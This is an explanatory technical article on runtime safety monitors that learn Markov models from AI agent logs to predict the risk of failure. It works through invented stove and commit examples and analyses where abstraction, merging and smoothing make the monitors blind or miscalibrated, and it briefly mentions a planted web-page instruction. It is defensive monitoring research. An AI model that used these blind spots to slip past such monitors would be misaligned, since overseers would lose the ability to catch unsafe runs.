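# Learning Markov models of AI agents from execution logs: abstraction, refinement and runtime safety monitoring

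## Agent logs, Markov models and the questions asked of them

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses what to call next, until the task ends or something stops it. A runtime safety monitor watches the agent as it runs and intervenes before it does harm. Some monitors fit a small probabilistic model, usually a Markov chain or a close relative, to logs of the agent's past runs, then use it to compute how likely the current run is to end badly. The technique comes from formal verification, the branch of computer science that proves properties of hardware and software from a mathematical model of the system. Agents don't come with such a model, so these monitors have to learn one from logs.

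### Why rules about single steps fire late

Agents fail in ways that ordinary programs mostly do not. *TriCEGAR* (Koohestani, Görpelioğlu and colleagues, 2026) lists several: an agent may choose the wrong tool because the context is ambiguous, repeat steps without making progress, commit code without running the tests, or behave differently after someone edits its prompt or tools. Many of these failures are transient. The same agent may succeed on the same task the next time, and developers will not find a faulty line of code that explains the failure.

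The usual verification tools do not suit AI agents well, for reasons Koohestani (2025) reviews in *AgentGuard*. Proving properties of the neural network itself is NP-hard and infeasible at the size of a modern language model. An external prover can check what the agent produces, such as a proof, a plan or a piece of code, but not the process that produced it. A finite-state machine can hold the agent to a prescribed order of steps, but it does not show which permitted path the agent will probably take. Koohestani therefore asks how likely the system is to fail within a given time or budget, instead of whether it will fail.

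An example from ProbGuard, a monitor its developers tested on simulated household agents and simulated cars, shows why this is useful. A household agent must never be out of the kitchen for longer than some time limit $T$ while the stove is on. Lighting the stove and walking into the next room are each safe on their own, but the danger builds up over several such steps. A rule that tests for the forbidden situation (stove on, agent elsewhere, time limit passed) becomes true only once that situation has occurred. The ProbGuard paper criticizes AgentSpec, an earlier rule-based framework from an overlapping team, for this limitation.

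A different rule could forbid the agent to leave the kitchen at all while the stove is on. That rule would fire early enough, but it would also stop an agent that goes to fetch a plate and comes straight back. How dangerous it is to leave depends on how often this particular agent returns in time. We can estimate that frequency from past runs, but someone writing a rule without them mostly cannot.

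### The vocabulary

A *trace* is the record of one run: the states the agent passed through and the actions it took between them. Each entry holds a *concrete state*, the full set of logged values at that step. For example, the household agent's log might show that at step 17 the stove is on and the agent is in the hallway, holding a plate, 40 seconds after leaving the kitchen. Koohestani and colleagues record a concrete state at every tool call and sort its variables into the fixed context of the task, workflow flags such as "tests passed", and running figures such as step counts and the size of the code change.

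Concrete states hardly ever repeat. *Automatically 'Verifying' Discrete-Time Complex Systems through Learning, Abstraction and Refinement* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2016) studies a water treatment plant whose log records 25 sensor readings and 26 control software variables, most of them decimal numbers. If every combination of values counts as a separate state, nearly every state occurs only once, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. The monitor therefore sorts concrete states into groups and treats each group as a single *abstract state*. It usually sorts them with *predicates*, which are yes/no tests on the logged variables. The stove example needs three predicates: whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time limit has passed. Three predicates allow at most eight abstract states, and fewer once impossible combinations are excluded.

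Grouping discards information, as a small example from Wang and colleagues shows. Two traces record a counter at four successive steps, as $\langle 0,0,1,1\rangle$ and $\langle 0,1,2,2\rangle$. The only predicate is "the counter exceeds 1". With 1 for true and 0 for false, the abstract traces are $\langle 0,0,0,0\rangle$ and $\langle 0,0,1,1\rangle$. The counter changes in both runs, but the first abstract trace does not show it.

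A *discrete-time Markov chain* (DTMC) consists of a set of states, a probability for starting in each, and a probability $Pr(s,s')$ of moving from any state $s$ to any state $s'$ at the next step. The probabilities out of each state add up to 1. Here is one for the stove, with invented numbers:

| From | To cooking | To away | To off | To hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooking (stove on, agent in the kitchen) | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0 |
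| Away (stove on, agent elsewhere, limit not reached) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

"Off" and "hazard" are final: a run that gets to either one stays there.

The *reachability probability* of a set of states is the probability that a run ever enters it. Write $a$ for the probability of ever reaching the hazard from "cooking" and $b$ for the same from "away". Each has to equal the average over the next step, so

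$$a = 0.5a + 0.2b, \qquad b = 0.5a + 0.5,$$

which gives $a = 0.25$ and $b = 0.625$. No single step leads from "cooking" to the hazard, so a check that looks one step ahead finds no risk there at all. Yet one run in four that stands at "cooking" ends in the hazard. Some monitors work with the complement, the probability of staying safe, which here is 0.75 at "cooking" and 0.375 at "away".

Programs for *probabilistic model checking* do this calculation for chains of any manageable size, and for more complicated properties. ProbGuard uses PRISM, while AgentGuard and TriCEGAR use Storm. The user states the requirement in a formal language. Wang and colleagues concentrate on the form $\mathcal{P}_{\leq r}(\mathbf{F}\,\varphi)$, which means that the probability of eventually ($\mathbf{F}$) reaching a bad state $\varphi$ is at most $r$. They set a bound instead of requiring "never" because a plant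 like theirs has its own defences. It shuts down when the water level leaves its permitted range, and the engineers want to know that such shutdowns are rare. The checker's answer is exact for the model it receives, but the checker cannot test whether that model fits the agent.

The chain assumes the *Markov property*, which means that the current state carries all the information in the history that bears on the future. This assumption is false for the stove chain because "away" covers both an agent that left ten seconds ago and an agent with one second left before the time limit. The chain gives both a risk of 0.625. A fourth predicate, such as "half the time limit has passed", would separate the two cases, but it would also add states and leave fewer observations for each. Whether the Markov property holds therefore depends partly on how the modeller defines the abstract states.

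A *Markov decision process* (MDP) adds actions. The probabilities of the next state depend on both the current state and the action chosen there. In Koohestani's example, a coding agent chooses to run its test suite, which may then pass, fail or time out. The textbook definition also includes a reward for each transition and a discount factor for later rewards. AgentGuard's formal description keeps both, with rewards such as +3 for a newly passing test and −5 for a regression. Safety questions can be asked without rewards or discounting. Koohestani and colleagues mark some states as success (for example, tests passed and change committed) and others as failure, and ask about reaching them.

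A risk figure means something different in a Markov chain than in a Markov decision process (MDP). In the stove chain, the 0.2 probability of moving from "cooking" to "away" reflects both the agent's habit of wandering off and whatever else happens in the house. The chain gives one risk figure per state, which assumes the agent behaves as it did in the logs. An MDP leaves the agent's choices open, so the probability of reaching a given state depends on how the agent chooses. The model checker therefore returns the lowest and highest values. $P_{\min}$ of failure is the risk if the agent always takes the action that keeps failure least likely, and $P_{\max}$ of success is the chance of success under the most favourable choices.

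*Runtime verification* checks actual executions against a specification, usually with a monitor attached to the stream of events. For example, a monitor can read an agent's tool calls and raise an alarm whenever the agent makes a commit without a passing test run before it. Such a monitor can give definite verdicts on the events it has observed. As Koohestani points out, it proves nothing about paths the agent has not taken. It can be extended to make predictions, for example by using a learned Markov model.

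Statistical model checking does not require a learned model. It samples runs and tests a hypothesis about them directly, which is roughly the same as counting how many past runs ended badly. Wang and colleagues raise three objections to it: it has trouble with properties that have no time limit, since every sampled run is finite; it gives no insight into why a property holds; and it has to start again from nothing for each new property. Runtime monitoring gives a more pressing reason to learn a model. A monitor needs an estimate of the risk from the run's current point, but the share of past runs that ended badly is a single number for the whole agent and doesn't change from step to step.

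### A log small enough to check by hand

Consider an invented log of 100 commits by a coding agent. The agent ran the tests before some of the commits, and they passed each time, but it made the rest without running any tests. After each commit, the build either succeeded or failed.

| Before the commit | Commits | Build broke | Build held |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests passed | 60 | 3 | 57 |
| No tests run | 40 | 30 | 10 |

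What a monitor predicts for the next commit will depend on whether it treats the two rows as two abstract states or as one.

### From log to intervention

The monitors differ in their parts, but the same five steps recur.

1. Log the run. A hook in the agent's loop writes down each action and the values of the variables that the developers selected. For a coding agent this happens at each tool call; for ProbGuard's simulated cars, at each control cycle of a tenth of a second.
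2. Abstract the log. Predicates sort every concrete state into an abstract one, and each trace becomes a sequence of abstract states.
3. Estimate the probabilities, in the main by counting how often one abstract state followed another.
4. Check the property. A model checker computes the probability of reaching an unsafe state from the state the run is in.
5. Act on the result, by comparing it with a threshold and then warning a person, adding a warning to the agent's prompt, or halting the run.

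In ProbGuard's illustration of the last two steps, the agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The learned chain gives a 0.86 probability of staying safe, which is below the safety threshold $\theta$ of 0.9, the lowest value the operator accepts. The monitor adds an alert to the agent's prompt, naming the rule at stake and the evidence for the prediction, and leaves it to the agent to turn the stove off first.

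ProbGuard gathers its traces before deployment and then keeps its Markov chain fixed, while AgentGuard keeps updating its MDP as the agent runs. Both require people to define the abstract states. TriCEGAR instead derives the states from a decision tree learned from the log, though developers still choose which variables to record.

### Where the monitors came from

The oldest of the systems, LAR (for learning, abstraction and refinement), was not designed for language models. Wang, Sun and colleagues, who first circulated it as a preprint in 2016, built it for cyber-physical systems, in which software controls physical equipment. In a water treatment plant, for example, the water is about as hard to model as the plant, so LAR learns a Markov chain from logs to avoid modelling either by hand. If the chain fails the check, LAR tests whether the abstraction caused the failure and, if so, adds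 a predicate. The title puts "verifying" in quotation marks because Wang and colleagues claim only that a property that passes the check holds if the learned model is correct. They mention runtime monitors only as one possible use of the models. They also assume that the system is deterministic once one observes all its variables, so that the randomness comes from where a run starts. This assumption is reasonable for pumps and valves, but a language model that samples its output adds randomness at every step.

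AgentGuard followed in September 2025, as a proof of concept by Roham Koohestani at JetBrains Research, with a program-repair agent as its example. ProbGuard appeared the same year as Pro2Guard and was renamed for publication at ASE 2026, a conference on automated software engineering. Jun Sun co-wrote both LAR and ProbGuard, so their similarity is unsurprising. Koohestani and colleagues presented TriCEGAR in January 2026 as the next step after AgentGuard. It cites neither LAR nor Pro2Guard, although its plan to check a learned model, examine the counterexample and split an abstract state is very close to what LAR had done for water plants. The two lines of work seem to have arrived at much the same design independently.

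*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of the wider field, places probabilistic monitors like ProbGuard midway between hard enforcement, which gives high assurance but scales poorly, and no verification. It also notes that these monitors need data from earlier runs in the domain where the agent will work.

A second, unrelated system is also called ProbGuard. Huang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *ProbGuard*, describe a guardrail against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a language model to produce harmful text. Like the monitor in the stove example, it estimates the probability of a bad outcome from a point partway through, but it does this for a single reply. It uses the model's probabilities for the first few words, and its training targets come from sampling 16 continuations of each beginning and counting how many a judge model rates unsafe. It involves no agent traces or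 Markov chain.

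## Turning logged states into abstract states

In the log of 100 commits, the build broke after 5% of the commits with passing tests and after 75% of the commits without a test run. A monitor that puts all 100 into one abstract state can only predict the average, 33%, which is much too high for the tested commits and much too low for the untested ones. A longer log would only make the estimate of that average more precise.

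There are three main ways to define abstract states. People can write the predicates by hand, an algorithm can merge points in the logged runs that seem to have the same future, or a decision tree can choose predicates on the logged variables.

### Predicates that people write

The ProbGuard paper defines the abstraction by a list of predicates $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_n$. The abstract state of a concrete state $v$ is the vector of answers,

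$$s(v) = (\varphi_1(v),\dots,\varphi_n(v)) \in \{0,1\}^n,$$

so $n$ predicates allow up to $2^n$ abstract states. A domain expert writes a formula for what counts as unsafe, and the learning algorithm takes its predicates from that formula. In the stove example, if the clock resets whenever the agent returns, an agent in the kitchen cannot have exceeded its time away, which leaves six of the eight vectors.

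The expert also declares which transitions are possible. For example, a simulated car that has collided cannot go on to reach its destination. These declarations override the data. The paper's formula assigns probability zero to an excluded transition even if it appears in the log, so if the expert excludes a transition by mistake, the error will not be visible in the learned probabilities.

The coding effort is modest, about 200 lines of Python for the household agents and 250 for the cars. The number of states is a more serious limit. Five predicates give 32 vectors, the largest model whose running time the paper reports, and twenty predicates would give over a million. The algorithm keeps only vectors that occurred in the traces, so the model stays small enough to store, but there may still be too little data to estimate its transition probabilities well.

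Taking predicates from the safety formula ensures that every abstract state is either entirely safe or entirely unsafe, because the formula is a combination of those predicates. But a safety rule describes the accident and may leave out what leads up to it. The rule "no collision has occurred" contains a single predicate, so it produces only two abstract states, and a Markov chain over them gives the same risk for a parked car as for one about to hit a lorry. ProbGuard evidently used more predicates than this for its cars, since its states under the collision rule include speed and priority, which the rule doesn't mention. For a left turn, it reports a risk of 47.15% for a slow car when no vehicle ahead has priority, and 56.78% when another vehicle does.

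### Merging points in runs that have similar futures

The 1994 algorithm ALERGIA and its successors build states from histories. They arrange the traces in a *prefix tree*, which has one node for each distinct beginning of a trace, and label each node with the number of traces that begin that way. Then they merge nodes that appear to represent the same state.

Wang and colleagues give an example of 100 abstract traces over a single predicate. Of these, 88 are $\langle 0,0,0,0\rangle$, two are $\langle 0,0,0,1\rangle$, two are $\langle 0,0,1\rangle$ and eight are $\langle 0,0,1,1\rangle$. All 100 begin with 00, and 90 begin with 000. If the algorithm merges the nodes for these two prefixes, the merged node has a count of $100+90=190$. Ten traces go from 00 to a 1 and two go from 000 to a 1, so the merged node leads to a 1 with probability $12/190$, about 0.06, and otherwise returns to itself.

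That last merge removes the fact that runs end. Only 12 of the 100 traces reached a 1, but a chain that keeps returning to the same state, with a 6% chance each time of leaving for "1", will eventually get there with probability 1. The same problem probably explains a result in Wang and colleagues' experiments. They gave two learning algorithms only the predicate in the property, for 13 configurations of four systems, including a simulated water plant. Every learned model returned 1, although the true probabilities ranged from about 0.09 to 0.64. Wang and colleagues blame an overly coarse abstraction and inappropriate merging. Their own tool fixed this by adding predicates, one of which gave the chain a terminal state in which nothing bad had happened.

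Whether two nodes merge depends on a *compatibility test*. The nodes must end in the same abstract state, and their futures must be similar. ALERGIA compares how often each next symbol followed, $f_1$ times out of $n_1$ at one node and $f_2$ out of $n_2$ at the other, and accepts the merge if

$$\left|\frac{f_1}{n_1}-\frac{f_2}{n_2}\right| < \sqrt{\tfrac12\ln\tfrac{2}{\varepsilon}}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_1}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_2}}\right).$$

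It repeats the comparison for the nodes that follow. The right-hand side comes from the Hoeffding bound, which limits how much an observed frequency is likely to differ from the true probability. AALERGIA, the variant that Wang and colleagues describe, also compares the probabilities of all longer continuations and uses a different tolerance, $\sqrt{6\varepsilon\ln n_1/n_1}+\sqrt{6\varepsilon\ln n_2/n_2}$, with $\varepsilon$ at least 1.

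The parameter $\varepsilon$ works in opposite directions in the two formulas. In *Learning Markov Decision Processes for Model Checking* (2012), which extends the Hoeffding version to MDPs under the name IOALERGIA, $\varepsilon$ bounds the probability of wrongly refusing a correct merge. A smaller value therefore loosens the test and gives a smaller model. In AALERGIA a larger $\varepsilon$ gives more merging and fewer states, as *Should We Learn Probabilistic Models for Model Checking?* (2016) also points out. Both algorithms choose the value automatically by maximizing the Bayesian Information Criterion, which for IOALERGIA is

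$$\log P_A(S) - \tfrac12 |A| \log N.$$

Here $P_A(S)$ is the probability that the learned model $A$ assigns to the data $S$, $|A|$ is its number of free parameters and $N$ is the number of symbols in the data. The score increases with fit and decreases with model size. The IOALERGIA test passes if either node has no observations, so missing data count as similarity, which matters when the test is used for safety.

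The commit log shows that merging can recover distinctions the logged variables miss, but may need a lot of data to do so. Suppose the log records only tool calls and build results, with no variable for passing tests. Then 60 traces begin "test, commit" and 40 begin "commit". Both nodes end in "commit", and their probabilities of a broken build differ by $0.75-0.05=0.70$. With $\varepsilon=0.05$, the Hoeffding tolerance is about 0.39, so ALERGIA keeps the nodes apart. It uses the order of events to recover a distinction that no logged variable expressed. AALERGIA's tolerance at its strictest setting is about $0.64+0.74=1.38$. No two probabilities can differ by that much, so it merges the nodes. It would need about 570 commits in the same proportions to separate them. Wang and colleagues rightly cite a proof that AALERGIA converges to the true chain as traces accumulate, but the proof doesn't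 guarantee that 100 commits are enough.

Later tools have adjusted the test. Merging two nodes usually forces further merges among their descendants, and ALERGIA tests each pair separately, so a single failed comparison can block a merge that was correct overall. *FlexFringe* (2022) describes a toolkit for learning probabilistic automata, which includes a likelihood-ratio test that evaluates the whole set of merges at once. *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (2025) uses human knowledge of the system to restrict merges. In its car alarm example, the car's physical state depends on whether the numbers of lock actions and door actions so far are odd or even, and the algorithm may merge only nodes with the same physical state. Developers of a coding agent could similarly prevent it from merging nodes where tests have passed with nodes where they haven't.

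Merging cannot entirely replace predicates, because it needs symbols that recur. The algorithms found nothing to merge in the water plant's raw readings and produced no model.

### TriCEGAR's predicate tree

Koohestani and colleagues let an algorithm choose the predicates. Each snapshot in their log is a tuple $\langle V_{goal}, V_{check}, V_{state}\rangle$ containing the task context, workflow flags and running figures described earlier. The flags can mark success and failure for the model checker, and the tree takes the running figures as input.

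The type of a variable determines which predicates the algorithm may try. For a number, it tries thresholds taken from the observed values, such as the midpoints between neighbouring values. For a yes/no flag, it tries the flag itself. For a collection, it tries whether the collection is empty or how many items it holds. Koohestani and colleagues also plan predicates for text, which the prototype does not support yet. These would compute an embedding (a list of numbers that represents the text's meaning) and test which side of a learned boundary it falls on.

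The tree starts with all snapshots in one group $B$ and labels each with the tool that the agent called next. Let $p_a$ be the share of snapshots in $B$ followed by tool $a$. The *entropy* of the group,

$$H(B) = -\sum_a p_a \log_2 p_a,$$

measures how unpredictable the next call is. It is 0 if the agent always calls the same tool and 1 bit if it calls two tools equally often. A predicate $\pi$ divides $B$ into $B_{true}$ and $B_{false}$, and its *information gain* is the resulting drop in average entropy:

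$$IG(B,\pi) = H(B) - \frac{|B_{true}|}{|B|}H(B_{true}) - \frac{|B_{false}|}{|B|}H(B_{false}).$$

The algorithm splits the group on the predicate with the largest gain, then repeats the procedure on each part. It is greedy, so it never reconsiders an earlier split. When no predicate's gain exceeds a threshold $\gamma$, the group becomes a leaf, and each leaf is an abstract state. At runtime, a new snapshot is tested against the predicates from the root down until it reaches a leaf.

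A tree can produce far fewer abstract states than a bit-vector. With $n$ splits it has only $n+1$ leaves, because each split applies only to the branch where it was informative. But the algorithm in the paper's appendix removes a variable from a branch after splitting on it. A branch that splits the step count at 10, for example, cannot later separate 11–50 steps from more than 50. For an agent whose risk rises gradually with time, as in the stove example, a single split may be too coarse.

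### Why the next tool call is a poor guide to risk

On the 100 commits, the tree puts tested and untested commits in the same leaf, even though that is the one split that matters. The next tool call is "commit" in every snapshot, so the entropy is 0 before any split, and every predicate, including "tests passed", has a gain of 0.

The result would be quite different if the tree used the build outcome as its label. The build broke 33 times in 100, which gives an entropy of 0.915 bits. After a split on "tests passed", the entropy is 0.286 bits among the 60 tested commits and 0.811 bits among the 40 untested ones. The weighted average is 0.496 bits, so the gain is about 0.42 bits.

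Real logs contain more than commits, so the tree will sometimes split on "tests passed" for another reason. Suppose the log also includes the 60 snapshots taken just before the agent ran its tests. In those snapshots the tests have not passed and the next call is the test tool, so "tests passed" now helps to predict the next call, with a gain of 0.35 bits. If no other variable predicts it better, the tree splits on "tests passed" and separates the tested commits from the untested ones. But suppose the developers also log a flag for "commit message written", which is true before every commit and false before every test run. This flag predicts the next call perfectly, with a gain of 0.95 bits, so the tree splits on it instead. Its "true" branch contains the original 100 snapshots, where "tests passed" again gains nothing. Logging one more useful variable has made the monitor worse, and the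 procedure gives the developers no warning of this.

A leaf that mixes tested and untested work also has no clear success label for the model checker, because the condition "tests passed and change committed" holds for some of its snapshots and fails for others. Their appendix mentions only an optional labelling function that aggregates over the concrete transitions. ProbGuard avoids this problem because it defines each abstract state by the truth values of its predicates, so a condition built from those predicates holds for either all of a state's snapshots or none.

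Koohestani and colleagues chose the next call, which they describe as a proxy, because it is available at every step but the last, requires no judgement about whether a run went well, and gives the tree a sensible starting point for later refinement. However, their planned refinement also scores splits by next actions, so it would produce the same score of zero on these commits.

### What the abstraction is supposed to preserve

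The choice of label also conflicts with how TriCEGAR's developers describe their abstraction, which they call *model-irrelevance*. The term comes from *Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006), which sorts abstractions into five types by what they preserve of the original MDP. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates the five types, along with a result about planning, which here means computing the best policy (the best choice of action in every state).

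| What the abstraction preserves | Is the best abstract policy also best in the original MDP? |
|---|---|
| The one-step model, meaning rewards and transitions (model-irrelevance) | Yes |
| The value of each action under every policy | Yes |
| The value of each action under the best policy | Yes |
| The best action and its value | Yes |
| The best action only | Not always |

Model-irrelevance is the strictest of these. As *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with State Abstraction* (2022), a survey, explains, it groups two states only if their rewards and their transitions between abstract states are the same. For the transitions, this means that any two grouped states $s_1$ and $s_2$ must satisfy

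$$\sum_{s'\in \bar s} P(s'\mid s_1,a) = \sum_{s'\in \bar s} P(s'\mid s_2,a)$$

for every action $a$ and every abstract state $\bar s$. Tested and untested commits clearly fail this condition, since the same action breaks the build with probability 0.05 in one case and 0.75 in the other. TriCEGAR's information gain contains no term for where an action leads, so nothing in it enforces the condition.

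The gain favours grouping states in which the agent tends to make the same choice. The closest entry in the table is the last, but the match is loose, because that entry concerns the best action and the agent's usual action may not be the best. The last entry is also the one where planning can fail. Walsh and colleagues give a small grid world in which this type of abstraction keeps only the horizontal coordinate, and a standard planner then returns a suboptimal policy. This matters for TriCEGAR because finding $P_{\max}$ of success is a planning problem, which the model checker solves on the abstract model.

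The next-action label also suits an MDP poorly. An MDP already conditions its probabilities on the action, so it loses nothing by grouping two states in which the agent behaves differently, provided each action has the same effects in both. If a coding agent searches for text in one kind of state and opens files in another, TriCEGAR may split them even if the effects of these actions don't differ between the two, leaving fewer observations for each. The label would suit a Markov chain like ProbGuard's somewhat better, because the chain's transition probabilities also depend on how often the agent chooses each action, though grouped states would still need matching outcomes.

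A log almost never satisfies the exact condition, because observed frequencies rarely coincide. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, raise the same problem with exact abstractions in general, which cannot group anything in environments where no two situations are alike, and study approximate versions instead. The compatibility tests in the ALERGIA family are approximate in roughly this sense, with a tolerance that shrinks as data accumulate. IOALERGIA learns an MDP and comes much closer to the abstraction that Koohestani and colleagues claim than their own tree does.

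### Other labels and their costs

The appendix to TriCEGAR allows labels other than the next tool call, including a signature of the rest of the trace and whether the run eventually violates the property. A tree can also use the next abstract state as its label, which is the most direct way to aim for model-irrelevance.

Wolfe and Barto (2006), in *Decision Tree Methods for Finding Reusable MDP Homomorphisms*, built a tree of this last kind. Like TriCEGAR's tree, it splits on information gain, but the gain measures how well a split predicts the next abstract state and an output that the designer cares about. This definition is circular because the abstract states are the tree's own leaves. The algorithm therefore grows a tree, relabels the data with the new leaves and grows it further, until the labels stop changing.

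Because of this circularity, one mistake can add many unnecessary states. Wolfe and Barto tested the method on a noisy ten-bit counter in which only the third and fourth lowest bits mattered. If the tree includes an irrelevant high bit by chance, that bit becomes part of the state. The tree then has to predict that bit, which requires the next lower bit, and so on. In one of 100 trials, the model grew to 80 states when 16 were enough, despite strict controls against overfitting. The other 99 trials produced the 16-state model.

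Eventual violation avoids the circularity and goes straight to the quantity that the monitor reports. On the commit log it would find the right split. Its costs lie mainly in the data:

- Someone has to establish how each run ended, and the label for a step arrives only after the run is over. A tree that learns while the agent works cannot use the current run.
- All the steps of a run share one outcome. A run of 50 steps supplies 50 labelled snapshots but only one independent observation of success or failure.
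- Violations are rare in any agent worth deploying. If 1% of snapshots carry the label "violation", the total entropy is 0.08 bits, and no predicate can gain more than that. Wolfe and Barto used a cutoff of 0.1 on information gain, which would stop the tree before its first split.
- The tree serves one property. A new safety rule needs new labels and a new tree.

Wolfe and Barto's experiments are relevant to the last two drawbacks because they compared their method with UTree, an older algorithm that splits states according to their expected future reward. UTree's trees had four or five fewer states, but it had to build a new tree for each task, whereas their method could reuse the same one. UTree also had to consider features in pairs, while their method could consider them one at a time. Wolfe and Barto suspect this was because UTree at first distinguishes only states with different rewards,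 and the rewarding states were rare. A label for rare failures would probably cause the same problem.

### Small logs and missing variables

Decision trees can split on noise, and TriCEGAR's threshold $\gamma$ does not always prevent this. In a group of six snapshots, three followed by one tool and three by another, a predicate that answers at random separates the two sets perfectly with probability $1/32$. If the tree tries 100 such predicates and they are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 96%. Numeric variables produce many candidate predicates, since every observed value can serve as a cutoff. A predicate that separates the sets by chance has an information gain of one bit, the maximum possible, so no reasonable $\gamma$ will reject it. Wolfe and Barto add a chi-squared test, which takes the number of observations into account, and a monitor that learns from a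 few dozen runs needs a similar check.

Koohestani and colleagues also propose limiting the tree's depth and number of leaves, and validating it on traces not used to build it. A depth limit of $d$ caps the model at $2^d$ states. But a limit keeps only the earliest splits, and with the next-action label those are the ones that best predict the agent's usual actions. The limit may therefore exclude the split that separates safe from dangerous actions.

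Greedy splitting can miss predicates that are informative only in combination, and more data will not fix this. Suppose a build breaks when the agent has changed exactly one of two linked files, and succeeds otherwise. If all four cases are equally common, knowing whether one file has changed leaves the risk at 50%, so neither predicate alone improves the prediction. The tree therefore stops splitting, although the two predicates together would determine whether the build breaks. Wolfe and Barto address this by trying combinations of up to $k$ features, but the computation required grows exponentially with $k$.

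None of the three methods can add a variable that is missing from the log. Merging can sometimes make up for a missing variable by using the order of events, as it did for the test runs, but only if the log records those events. Wang and colleagues explicitly assume that the logged variables capture enough of the system's behaviour. This is more plausible for a plant with 25 sensors than for a language model, because what an agent does next depends on all the text in its context. If a web page in that context contains a planted instruction to delete a directory, the run may be in serious danger even though nothing in the step count, the test flag or the list of changed files indicates it.

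## Estimating the model and computing the risk

Once every logged state belongs to an abstract state, estimating a Markov chain is mostly counting. If the traces contain $n_i$ steps out of state $s_i$, and $n_{ij}$ of them lead to $s_j$, the estimated probability of moving from $s_i$ to $s_j$ is $n_{ij}/n_i$. In the ProbGuard paper's stove example, 184 steps start with the stove off and the agent in the kitchen. The agent turned the stove on in 31 of them, so the estimate is $31/184$, or 16.85%.

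### Events missing from the log

Counting works well for common transitions, but dangerous transitions are usually rare. Suppose an agent has visited a state 30 times and never made an unsafe move from it. Counting then gives an estimated probability of zero for an unsafe move. But if the true probability were 5%, the agent would make no unsafe move in 30 visits about one time in five ($0.95^{30}\approx 0.21$).

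ProbGuard deals with this by *Laplace smoothing*, which adds a small constant $\alpha$ to each count before dividing:

$$\hat P(s_j\mid s_i)=\frac{n_{ij}+\alpha}{n_i+k_i\,\alpha}.$$

Here $k_i$ is the number of successors the domain expert allows from $s_i$. Transitions the expert excluded keep probability zero. The ProbGuard paper sets $\alpha=1$, on the grounds that this is standard practice. With four allowed successors, the unsafe move that never happened in 30 visits gets a probability of $(0+1)/(30+4)=1/34$, about 2.9%.

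The 2.9% risk applies on every visit to the state, so it accumulates. If the run passes through the state 20 times, the probability of at least one unsafe move is $1-(33/34)^{20}$, about 45%. Four visits are enough to lower the predicted probability of staying safe to 0.89, so a monitor with a safety threshold of 0.9 would intervene because of an event that is not in the log at this state.

The result depends heavily on the constant. With $\alpha=0.1$, the risk falls to about 0.3% per visit and 6% over 20 visits, compared with 45% over 20 visits for $\alpha=1$. We cannot use the log to choose between these values, because 30 uneventful visits are compatible with both, and standard practice is a weak reason to prefer $\alpha=1$. The choice hardly matters where data are plentiful. Adding 1 to each of four counts would move the stove estimate only from 16.85% to 17.02%.

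*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) also uses $\alpha=1$, but without an expert's list of allowed transitions. Its tool, TraceToChain, groups the steps of agent runs into $m$ clusters and adds two final states, success and fatal failure. It smooths over all $m+2$ possible successors, so every cluster has some probability of ending in failure at the next step. This avoids mistakes in an expert's list, but assigns positive probability to transitions that may be impossible. The table applies the estimators to the same 30 visits.

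| Estimator | Risk per visit | Risk over 20 visits |
|---|---|---|
| Plain counting | 0 | 0 |
| $\alpha=0.1$, four allowed successors | 0.3% | 6% |
| $\alpha=1$, ten clusters and two final states | 2.4% | 38% |
| $\alpha=1$, four allowed successors | 2.9% | 45% |

TraceToChain also reports an interval around each estimate, which ProbGuard does not. It treats the smoothed counts as a Bayesian posterior, a probability distribution over the possible values of the true transition probability. For the case with four allowed successors and $\alpha=1$, this gives a 95% interval of 0.08% to 10.6% per visit, or 1.5% to 89% over 20 visits. The 45% figure is therefore weak evidence about the agent, and a monitor that compares it with a threshold treats it as much more exact than it is.

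Smoothing can also fail when it is most needed, which is when no logged run ended in an accident. The pseudocode in the ProbGuard paper builds the model only from abstract states that occur in the traces. With no accidents in the traces, the model has no unsafe state for smoothing to add a transition to, so the estimated risk is exactly zero. The text beside the pseudocode instead defines the state space as all combinations of predicate values, which would include the unsafe ones, and smoothing would then make the risk positive.

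TriCEGAR uses raw frequencies without smoothing and treats any unobserved transition as absent. Koohestani and colleagues acknowledge that sparse data may make early estimates unstable, which is normally a reason to smooth, but they want the model to contain only observed behaviour. This suits two other uses of the model, spotting unusual runs and checking whether the log supports a counterexample, but it suits risk prediction badly. If a failure has never followed some tool call, the model gives it probability zero, whether the agent has made that call twice or two thousand times.

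For its simulated cars, ProbGuard also uses plain frequencies, learned from 30 traces per scenario. Its developers chose not to use smoothing because a car stays in the same abstract state in more than 99.9% of steps, and the statistical guarantee would have required an impractically large log. As a result, a dangerous transition missing from the traces gets probability zero.

### Whose choices the probabilities include

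TriCEGAR differs from ProbGuard in another way: it also counts which tool the agent called, and estimates

$$P(s,a,s')=\frac{C(s,a,s')}{C(s,a)},$$

where $C(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent called tool $a$ in state $s$, and $C(s,a,s')$ the number of those calls that led to $s'$. These counts give an MDP, while ProbGuard's give a Markov chain.

A simple formula connects the two. Let $\pi(a\mid s)=C(s,a)/C(s)$ be the share of visits to $s$ on which the agent chose tool $a$. Then, without smoothing, the chain's transition probability is

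$$P(s'\mid s)=\sum_a \pi(a\mid s)\,P(s,a,s').$$

A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions. Fixing a policy turns an MDP into a chain, which is an MDP with one choice in each state (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026, *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm*). *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models* (2025) uses this construction with a language model as the policy, then examines the resulting chain with a model checker.

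The log of 100 commits shows what each model keeps. Treat "commit at once" and "run the tests, then commit" as two actions available when a change is ready. A chain that starts from "change ready" weights the risk of each action by how often the agent chose it, and gives the overall average of

$$0.4\times0.75+0.6\times0.05=0.33.$$

The MDP keeps the 75% and the 5% separate and leaves out how often the agent chose each action.

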